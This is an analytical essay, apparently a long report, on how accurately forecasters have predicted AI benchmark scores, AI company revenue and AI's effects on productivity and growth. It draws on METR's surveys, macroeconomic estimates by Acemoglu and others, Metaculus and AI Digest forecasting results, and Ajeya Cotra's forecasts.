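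From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable their work was because of AI, since people may use AI for tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but it might add little to the project. The median answers to three versions of that question were between 1.4 and 2 times.

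Working three times as fast means saving 67% of the time, far more than the 18% METR measured for the returning developers. Better tools and selection in the trial could explain some of the gap, but there are good reasons to suspect that respondents exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

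The respondents also estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 estimate refers to the months when METR was measuring a slowdown among a different group of people. METR would like to survey the same respondents again, but this would only compare their 2027 forecast with what they believe by then.

### How well the 2025 result describes current tools

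The tools in the first trial are now far out of date. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The average task in the trial took two hours, so many of the tasks were probably too long for the best AI of early 2025 to finish reliably. Two hours is well within the range of current systems on METR's test tasks, but messy real projects are harder for AI.

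The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a fact about AI in late 2026. A fair trial today might well find savings as large as the experts forecast, but their forecasts would still be wrong, because they were asked about the earlier tools. The finding that people overestimate their own savings may hold for longer, since it doesn't depend on a particular model, but the evidence for it comes mainly from these 16 developers.

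Another experiment suggests that the experts' forecasts would have been about right for easier work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took 26 minutes on average. Participants worked either alone or with one of 13 AI models, for a fixed payment per task and a bonus for good work. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses, roughly equivalent to finishing in 45% less time. Other professionals gave the work done with AI better grades.

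Unlike METR's developers, these participants did short tasks that came with everything they needed. The benefit was much smaller, and could have been due to chance, for tasks that involved several steps and other software, such as making a chart and emailing it. Participants had only a text chatbot without the tools that newer agents use, so this finding is probably also out of date.

Merali also found that better models saved more time, about 8% for each year of progress, but did not improve the finished work. On analysis and writing tasks, the strongest models scored around 6 out of 7 on their own. People using those models scored about 4.3, the same as people using much weaker ones, apparently because they made good answers worse. Even a forecaster who predicted the models' progress exactly could have overestimated the quality of the work people did with them.

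### The arithmetic of the large forecasts

Economists often use a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate how savings on individual tasks affect productivity across the economy. The gain in productivity is approximately the share of the economy's costs that a technology affects, multiplied by the average saving on those costs. For example, if a set of tasks accounts for 2% of all costs and AI makes them 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.2%.

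Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity rises when an economy produces more with the same amount of labor and capital.

Merali describes the numbers behind this estimate and replaces some of them:

| Input | Acemoglu | Merali |
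|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Average gain on those tasks | 27% | 175% |
| Labor's share of the costs | 57% | 57% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating within ten years | About 22% (implied by the total) | 100% |
| Gain in productivity over ten years | 0.66% | About 20% |

Two inputs account for the entire 30-fold difference between the results. Acemoglu took the 27% from early studies of call-center workers and people doing writing tasks. Merali started from the 81% in the new experiment and assumed that AI would keep improving at the same rate, which gives 175% by the middle of the decade. Acemoglu also assumed that most exposed tasks would not be worth automating within ten years, while Merali assumed that all of them would be, because running AI costs so little compared with paying a professional.

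Merali's 20% is probably too high even on those assumptions. Hulten's theorem is calculated from the cost saving, which can't be more than 100%. If workers become 175% more productive, the labor cost of each task falls by about 64%, and using 64% gives a total of about 7%. The theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it is less reliable for larger savings.

But Merali's main criticism of Acemoglu is a good one. Acemoglu's 27% comes from early AI systems and doesn't allow for improvement, though models have since improved a great deal. His estimate also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific research. Acemoglu, however, argues that even 0.66% could be too high. One reason to take this seriously is that savings on simple tasks may not carry over to harder ones, as METR's first trial illustrates.

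Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast of AI's effect on output is four to six times Acemoglu's. The bank expected AI to add 7%, or $7 trillion, to world output over ten years, as Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI*. That amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu's estimate for US output is 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* Comparing the bank's 7% with Acemoglu's 0.66% gives a gap of more than ten times, but the 0.66% covers only total factor productivity, while total output also rises when companies invest in new equipment.

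Most of this gap could come from different assumptions about how much companies will use AI, more than about how useful it is. Goldman assumed widespread adoption, while Acemoglu assumed that most of the possible automation wouldn't pay for itself in time. If every exposed task were worth automating, Acemoglu's other inputs would give a productivity gain of 19.9% × 27% × 57%, or about 3.1%. Output would then grow by roughly 5% to 7% if it rose in the same proportion to productivity as in his estimate. The comparison is rough because Goldman used its own method and forecast the world economy rather than the US one.

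Other forecasts were higher than both. Walsh also cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, which would be 17% to 26% of world output on the scale implied by Goldman's figures. But one of the best-known economic forecasts from these years predicted almost no gain.

### US growth and the building of data centers

The government first estimated that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised its estimate to 4.3%, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Quarterly growth varies widely. In 2025 it was 0.1% in the first quarter, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth.

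AI contributed to the growth in 2026, but much of its contribution came from building and equipping data centers. In the first estimate, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment rose at 37.4% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). This spending counts toward gross domestic product (GDP) when it happens, whether or not the computers ever make anyone more productive.

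Investment figures also overstate how much the buildout adds to GDP, because many of the chips are imported. Chip imports rose sharply in the third quarter. If a company spends $100 million on servers that contain $80 million of imported parts, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $20 million.

AI construction may also displace other building. National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that construction of business structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, and that companies in some areas can't find construction workers. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter.

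The same commentary attributes much of the 3.8% growth in consumer spending to rising share prices, because wages have barely grown faster than prices. If investors' hopes for AI pushed up those shares, AI is raising GDP in a third way, because people who feel richer spend more. That growth would depend on investors' expectations of AI and could reverse if those expectations fell.

Goldman and Acemoglu forecast the gains from using AI, so a construction boom is weak evidence for Goldman's forecast and against Acemoglu's, even when it raises GDP by more than either expected for the year.

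### US productivity

Gains from using AI should appear in labor productivity, or output per hour of work. These are the official figures for US businesses outside farming, from CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* and the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

US worker productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, Mutikani reports in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated this before the government raised its estimate of GDP, so it may revise the figure upward. But it put first-quarter growth at only 0.8%, so growth over a full year is a better guide.

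US labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), so growth has returned to its long-run rate after an unusually slow period.

The improvement of 0.7 points a year matches the extra growth that Goldman's forecast implies, but AI can't be responsible for all of it, because the period began three years before ChatGPT came out. Since ChatGPT's release, productivity growth peaked in 2024, then slowed while AI systems became much more capable and more people used them. AI may still have had an effect, because other influences may have pulled productivity down in 2025 and 2026, but the timing is not evidence of one.

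Labor productivity can also rise without any gain in efficiency. If a company buys more machines, each worker produces more, even if the company is no better at turning labor and capital into goods. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) cites Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labor. That means less of the improvement can have come from using AI. Total factor productivity, which Acemoglu forecast, would measure gains from AI use better.

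These results are compatible with large savings for some people. Programmers and researchers are a small part of the workforce, so even if METR's survey respondents were right about themselves, the effect on the national average could be modest.

### Testing Goldman's and Acemoglu's forecasts

Acemoglu's estimate works out to less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small to detect in these statistics. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) revised its count of hours worked. Together with the latest quarter's data, the revision raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, an increase about three times as large as the annual effect Acemoglu expects from AI.

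National data could still show that Acemoglu was wrong. If AI's contribution to total factor productivity is large enough by 2034 for economists to measure with confidence, it will almost certainly exceed 0.66%. His forecast seems more likely to be too low than too high, given how much AI has improved since the studies he relied on, but the data so far show no clear sign that it is too low.

Goldman's forecast is harder to refute because its ten-year period starts with widespread adoption, which nobody has defined. If the period started when the bank published the forecast, it ends in 2033, and productivity would need to grow faster than it otherwise would have for most of that time. If the gains have not arrived by then, the forecast's defenders can say that the period started later.

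## When the same forecasters answer both kinds of question

Most low benchmark forecasts come from registered contests such as Hypermind's, while most high job-loss predictions come from public statements by other people, such as Amodei, and often have longer deadlines.

These differences could create the asymmetry on their own. Suppose 100 economists forecast next year's unemployment rate and their median is exactly right, but newspapers quote only the five highest answers. Readers will wrongly conclude that forecasters as a group exaggerate job losses.

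It is fairer to ask one group both kinds of question, with similar deadlines and the same reward for accuracy. LEAP does this, but the outcomes of its employment forecasts are not yet known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 tech companies through 2040. That is close to the current share and about half the 15% share in 2019 and 2023. So the panel whose median forecast was too low on LiveCodeBench Pro does not expect these companies to stop hiring beginners, although a 7% share would still mean far fewer jobs for beginners if the companies hired far fewer people overall.

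A Metaculus tournament and a survey by the website AI Digest already have results for both benchmarks and some wider effects of AI.

### A Metaculus tournament on AI progress

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a prize tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with question deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Javier Prieto analyzed those 69 to see whether the Metaculus forecasts tended to predict faster or slower progress than occurred (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

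For each question, Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's final distribution at which the true value landed. Where a lower number meant faster progress, he flipped the scale so a high percentile always meant more progress than expected. If the forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the percentiles should be spread evenly, with about a tenth below the 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed spread and an even one, showed no evidence of bias across the 69 questions.

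Opposite errors can cancel out, however. If twenty results land in the top half of their forecasts and twenty in the bottom half, the forty together may look unbiased. Prieto therefore separated the questions into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Forecasts compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best scores on text and image tests | Too low |
| Computing power | Chip performance per dollar, total capacity of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Too high |
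| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of tech companies, their weight in a US share index | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

This looks like the familiar asymmetry, but the statistical evidence is weakest for the economic questions. Prieto calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average percentile in each category. The interval for benchmarks did not overlap those for computing power and publications, but it overlapped the one for economic indicators by two percentage points, so he noted in a footnote that economics might be an exception. However, a regression comparing the other three categories with benchmarks found a significant difference for each (*p* < 0.01).

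The two results are compatible, because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the estimates is significant. If two equally wide intervals just touch, the *p*-value for the difference is about 0.006. More importantly, the gap between the categories comes mostly from the errors on benchmarks, since the economic forecasts were close to unbiased. Both tests treat the questions as independent, which probably overstates the evidence, because share prices tend to move together, as do benchmark scores.

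The economic questions are also a poor substitute for predictions about work. They were about share prices, which depend on interest rates and investors' moods as well as on AI, and none of the economic examples in the analysis covers unemployment or productivity. Prieto had similar doubts about the other categories. The fastest supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and some have none of the graphics chips that AI developers use. The number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release, and nobody else had thoroughly checked the analysis.

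The forecasts were generally not very good. Metaculus gives a score of zero to a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range, and a higher score to one that puts extra probability near the true value. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. When the crowd overestimated progress, it was often badly wrong. The result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

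Prieto found no sign that accuracy depended on how far ahead people were forecasting. This gives some reassurance about comparing forecasts with different deadlines. But he mainly compared periods of less than a year with periods of about two years, so we can infer little about the accuracy of a five-year unemployment forecast.

The forecasters also weren't exactly the same people throughout. Between 25 and 100 people answered each question, and those who chose the benchmark questions may have known or expected different things from those who chose the economic ones. A mix of Metaculus's top forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier set of AI questions on the site, from late 2019 and early 2020. Prieto found no bias in those forecasts, but only 34 questions had resolved, too few to compare categories.

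### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey allows a closer comparison of the two kinds of question, because people answered them together and every question had the same deadline, the end of 2025. Epoch AI and the survey's organizers analyzed the 421 forecasters' answers. The organizers included members of the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario.

These forecasters seemed especially likely to exaggerate both AI's progress and its effects. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

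| Question | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
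| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, though only just above it for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. With unbiased forecasters, at least four of five results would be above the median about 19% of the time, so this is no evidence of a general tendency to underpredict. These forecasts were much better than the 2021 forecasts for MATH.

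The FrontierMath result makes the group look slightly more accurate than it was. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterward. These errors offset each other, so the group as a whole came within a point of the outcome. The later respondents had also started from OpenAI's own measurement of o3, whereas Epoch AI, whose scores settled the question, measured the model at closer to 19%.

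Cybench was the clearest benchmark miss, with forecasts that were too low. Many of the forecasters who explained their answers expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers invites scrutiny. Others said the benchmark was hard but didn't extend its recent trend. The group's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because companies were training their models with that test in mind and this raised scores less than forecasters expected. OSWorld is harder to judge because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting value and the outcome come from somewhat different tests.

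The group also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' dangers. The median probabilities of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk of models acting on their own and 30% for the risk of helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. If the three were unrelated, the forecasts imply about a 12% chance of all three rising, so the result is only mild evidence that the group's probabilities were too low. The biggest error was about weapons. Many forecasters reasoned that a model would struggle to invent a new threat, but OpenAI's rule also covered models that gave beginners meaningful help, which happened sooner than the group expected.

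Revenue surprised the forecasters more than any benchmark did. About a third of those who answered each question also gave an 80% interval. The share of these intervals that included the result was between 70% and 87% on the five benchmarks, but only 58% on revenue. All the forecasters face the same outcome on a question, so one unusual year can lower that share even if everyone judged their uncertainty well. Still, these were enthusiasts forecasting revenue for one year, and they were too low by almost half.

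### How much of the revenue error came from a bad starting figure

The survey's $4.7 billion figure was out of date. It included OpenAI's annualized revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI had reached about $5.5 billion and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. People who multiplied the survey's figure by their expected growth were bound to end up too low.

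The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $21.8 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. The old starting figure therefore accounts for roughly $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion error, and the other $8.6 billion arose because respondents underestimated growth. Epoch AI made a similar correction and got $19.2 billion, assuming growth of three times a year, the top of the range that many respondents mentioned.

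The forecasters' growth rate had a sensible basis. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. Extending the 2024 trend would have given a figure a little below the corrected forecast. Growth then sped up, which is unusual for companies already earning billions.

Some people may also have misread the question, which asked for annualized revenue in December rather than total revenue for 2025. For a company growing this fast, the annual total is much lower. Epoch AI doubts that misreading explains much. Of the 33 people who gave reasons for their revenue forecast, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the total. Someone who confused the two but multiplied the survey's starting figure by an expected growth rate would still have produced an annualized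 figure.

Metaculus (2024) posted the identical question, and its seven forecasters made almost the same forecast. Their median was $15.7 billion, with half of their probability between $8.7 billion and $29.8 billion. Seven is a very small sample, but the agreement suggests that the error wasn't limited to AI Digest's readers.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the survey. She recorded her answers on December 13, 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. Reviewing them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts were too high for almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low for revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion. She called this "the reverse of the conventional wisdom" that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate usefulness.

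Her errors reversed the usual pattern more completely than the group's did, since the group's benchmark forecasts were, if anything, a little low. She thought she had made the usual error in earlier years, but she had no recorded forecasts to check.

Cotra misread the revenue question as asking for the year's total, which was very close to the $17 billion she forecast. But she concluded that the match was a coincidence, because she must have reached her answer by multiplying the survey's starting figure. She had expected revenue to grow almost fourfold. The same growth from the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, about a fifth below the outcome. The bad starting figure therefore accounts for more than half of her error.

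It is hard to generalize from a forecaster who came third out of hundreds, but her score shows that someone can be accurate overall and still badly misjudge the size of AI's commercial growth. The AI Futures Project's staff made a different mix of errors. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the three who shared their names did well on Cybench and public concern, but predicted scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

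### The forecasts for 2026 so far

In January 2026, Cotra published median forecasts for the end of the year. One was for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculated at the time by fitting a single scale to 37 benchmarks. The index can keep rising after individual benchmarks approach 100%, and Epoch AI can add new benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, but Cotra estimated that a score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems.

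| Measure | January 2026 | Cotra's median for December 31 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 |
| Combined annualized revenue | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | About $131 billion |
| 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

All three figures are already above her medians with almost four weeks of the year left. The differences are much smaller than the revenue error for 2025.

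Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). The gain so far this year is 20 points. Cotra had expected 15 over the whole year, close to the recent trend of 15.5. This comparison assumes that Epoch AI hasn't rescaled the index since January.

AI Digest ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on January 25, and the prediction market Manifold copied some of its questions. Traders there bet on the outcomes, and the prices can be read as probabilities. In April, traders on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* put a 28% chance on a score from 170 up to 175, the most likely range, and the median was about 174. In March, the median on *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* was just under four months, close to the 3.6 months METR reported in November. Both markets are still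 open. The traders may not have taken the survey, and they had a few more months of evidence than Cotra did.

In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. On Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her month-old forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's latest figure of 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast than to the revised one. But it comes from METR's new tasks, and she was thinking of the kind of work in the old set. She may have overreacted to one noisy estimate, or she may have been right about tasks that METR could no longer use to compare models.

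She also made forecasts about ten particular tasks, an easier one and a harder one in each of five areas. She gave AI an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026, and a 20% chance for each harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored the forecasts in August, with help from two AI models. AI was well ahead in mathematics. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and she judged that AI had more or less met her harder standard of producing publishable research, although people disputed whether it could write the paper unaided. Models had also finished a Pokémon game.

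Cotra thought AI had every skill needed to plan a child's birthday party for 20 guests, but she knew of no clear case where it had planned one from start to finish. Planning a wedding for 100 people was still far off. Such events require an agent to deal reliably with guests and suppliers over weeks, which is more like many real jobs than solving a mathematics problem is. She estimated that the milestones overall were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but added that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to suit AI.

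### Checking the revenue forecast for 2026

The $131 billion figure adds two numbers from different dates. Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $81 billion on October 31, up from $71 billion a month earlier, according to a company filing reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI had about $50 billion at the end of November, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Cotra's forecast also included xAI, but its revenue was too small to affect the comparison much. You and Bye put xAI's annual revenue below $1 billion before SpaceX bought the company.

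Anthropic's recorded sales support its annualized figures. Its sales from July to September were $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which is about $68 billion at an annual rate. That is between the annualized revenue reported at the end of July ($65 billion) and the figure for the end of September ($71 billion), as expected for a company growing through the quarter.

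Adding the two companies' revenues together is less straightforward. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. OpenAI's annualized figure also combines the value of active subscriptions with a projection from recent usage, rather than just multiplying a month's revenue by twelve.

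Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) shows roughly how much the accounting matters. News reports in September had put OpenAI at $70 billion, which counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. On that basis the two companies' total would be about $151 billion. If OpenAI's method reduced Anthropic's revenue by the same proportion, Anthropic's $81 billion would become about $58 billion and the total about $108 billion, almost exactly what Cotra forecast. This is only a rough check, because the two companies probably don't sell the same proportion through partners. Her forecast was too low by the published figures, but it may have been about right under a stricter definition of revenue.

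The companies themselves seem to have expected less. Epoch AI cites reports to investors that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for four times or less. Applied to their annualized revenue at the end of 2025, about $21 billion and $9 billion, those rates give about $46 billion for OpenAI and at most $36 billion for Anthropic, or at most $82 billion together. OpenAI's $50 billion is close to its budgeted figure, but Anthropic's $81 billion is more than twice its own. Companies may budget below their median forecast because overspending can bankrupt them, but executives with access to the sales data evidently did not plan for growth on this scale.

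OpenAI's growth has since slowed. Its annualized revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles for the combined total were $60 billion and $300 billion. Nothing in the recent figures suggests the total will reach $300 billion by December 31, so it will almost certainly fall inside her range.

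### Which part of the asymmetry survives

Forecasters underpredicted benchmark scores up to 2023 in both the Metaculus tournament and the Hypermind contest, and neither result depends on comparing cautious contestants with outspoken executives. But by 2025, a group that already expected rapid progress made benchmark forecasts that were close on average, and Cotra's individual forecasts were mostly too high.

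The evidence that forecasters expect too much economic effect is much weaker when the same people answer both kinds of question. Metaculus forecasts of share prices were not clearly biased. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue by almost half, and correcting the starting figure removes less than half of that error. Forecasters did overestimate the number of papers and the level of public concern, but both measure how much attention AI gets, which can stay low even if AI earns a great deal of money.

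In its analysis, Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Epoch AI suggests that revenue may be a counterexample, since AI companies' sales grew faster than even the optimists had forecast. This growth is good evidence that customers have found AI useful, but weak evidence that it has displaced many workers. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and keeps all its lawyers, the AI company's revenue rises by that amount and employment stays the same. Productivity may not change much either, particularly if the lawyers spend the time they save on checking the AI's work.

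AI revenue is also small compared with the economy as a whole. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which is well under 1% of the world economy. Revenue can therefore grow fourfold in a year and still have too small an effect to see in national statistics.

None of the resolved questions in these two sources measured job losses. The closest was about public concern. A few people forecast that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's main problem, and some of them expected job losses to alarm the public in 2025. The actual share stayed below 1%. This weakly suggests that some registered forecasters, like some executives, overpredict job losses, but it isn't evidence that the typical forecaster in the survey did.

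## Which signals forecasters misread

Almost any explanation of a bad forecast sounds convincing once the result is known. Perhaps the people who forecast MATH scores stuck too closely to the current record, or the people who predicted mass job loss assumed that firms would use AI for everything it can do. Each explanation fits the error that suggested it, so it is more useful to check it against other results, including those where forecasters were about right or wrong in the opposite direction.

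### Anchoring on the current score

Anchoring means that people start from a number they have been shown and adjust it too little. Hypermind's website showed the 2021 contestants the MATH record of 6.9%, and they forecast that it would rise to 12.7%. If anchoring caused this low forecast, forecasts should be too close to the starting value on most benchmarks, and people who see a higher starting value should give higher forecasts.

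*AI forecasting two years in* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament initially gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts a great deal after taking Minerva's 50.3% into account. Any sensible forecaster would have done the same after that result, so the change doesn't show whether they were anchoring or learning.

The AI Digest survey accidentally provides a better comparison, because its organizers updated the starting score for SWE-bench Verified from 55% to about 72% several weeks after the survey opened. Epoch AI found that some people with lower forecasts seemed to have reasoned from the 55% figure. Even so, the group's median forecast of 88% was higher than the actual result. The 2021 contestants also expected more progress on adversarial robustness than occurred, which is the opposite of the error anchoring would cause. Anchoring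 probably lowered some forecasts, but it seems too weak to explain a miss as large as the one on MATH.

Anchoring doesn't explain the low revenue forecasts for 2025 either, because respondents expected revenue to more than triple from the survey's outdated starting figure.

### The MATH forecast in log-odds

Another possible cause is that benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets the curve's steepness. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If capability rises steadily, someone who extends a straight line from the bottom of the S will forecast scores that are too low.

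The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In this model they equal *α*(*C* − *D*), so steady progress in capability becomes a straight line rather than a curve. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower scores have negative log-odds.

The contestants expected the MATH record to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. That was a gain of 43.4 percentage points instead of 5.8, or more than seven times as much. In log-odds, the record rose from −2.60, which is ln(0.069/0.931), to 0.01. This gain of 2.61 was about four times the 0.67 they expected, since a score of 12.7% has log-odds of −1.93. The same gain in log-odds adds more percentage points when a score is near 50% than when it is near zero, so the miss looks larger in percentage points, but it is large on both measures.

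The contestants' forecasts for later years show that they had not ignored the curve:

| June | 2021 forecast | Log-odds | Record | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| 2023 | 21% | −1.32 | 69.6% | 0.83 |
| 2024 | 31% | −0.80 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | 97% (500-problem subset) | 3.48 |

Forecasters expected scores to rise by 6 percentage points in the first year and 21 in the last, which makes sense if they thought scores were approaching the steep part of an S-curve. In log-odds, their forecasts rise by 0.5 to 0.9 a year, which is close to a straight line. They were roughly right about the shape of the curve but underestimated how fast scores would rise. They expected a total gain of 2.68 in log-odds over four years, and AI systems gained almost that much in one.

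Later forecasters made a milder version of the same mistake. In July 2022 the Metaculus community expected a MATH score of 88% in June 2025, according to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. That forecast implied a gain of 0.66 a year in log-odds, almost exactly the pace the 2021 contestants had expected. The actual gain from 2022 to 2024 was about 1.1 a year.

The S-curve is less helpful near the top because it is hard to tell where scores will level off. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted several curves to the record scores from 2020 to 2025. The best fit for MMLU was an S-curve that levels off at 94%, but it had four parameters and only seven data points. It beat a straight line by about one point on AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, which is too small a difference to mean much. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best curve levels off at 104%, above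 the maximum possible score.

Some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench Verified to reach about 90% because scores were already on the steep part of an S-curve. The result was 80.9%, so reasoning from the curve helped make their forecasts too high.

Time horizons have no maximum, which makes a slowdown even harder to predict. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) found that an S-curve fit METR's data better than exponential growth did, though the S-curve used more parameters than METR's own curve. The paper argues that future growth depends on whether researchers find another improvement as large as reasoning models. METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown.

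### A new test with no trend

Even if the contestants had the shape of progress right, they got its speed so wrong because in 2021 they had almost no earlier MATH scores to calculate it from. A reader of Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* recalled that the only results available then were for GPT-2 and GPT-3, both from the paper that introduced the test.

Comparing the models in "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) would have misled forecasters. The largest GPT-3 model scored 5.2%, while a version of GPT-2 less than a hundredth of its size, with extra mathematical training, scored 6.9%. Models also did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. A careful reader in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that neither larger models nor written-out reasoning would help much. A year later, Minerva scored 50% with a method that included written-out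 reasoning.

In one promising result from the same paper, extra training on mathematics allowed a small model to match a model 130 times larger that lacked this training. The result was easy to overlook because the small model still scored only about 5%. Minerva's developers later used far more mathematical text for training.

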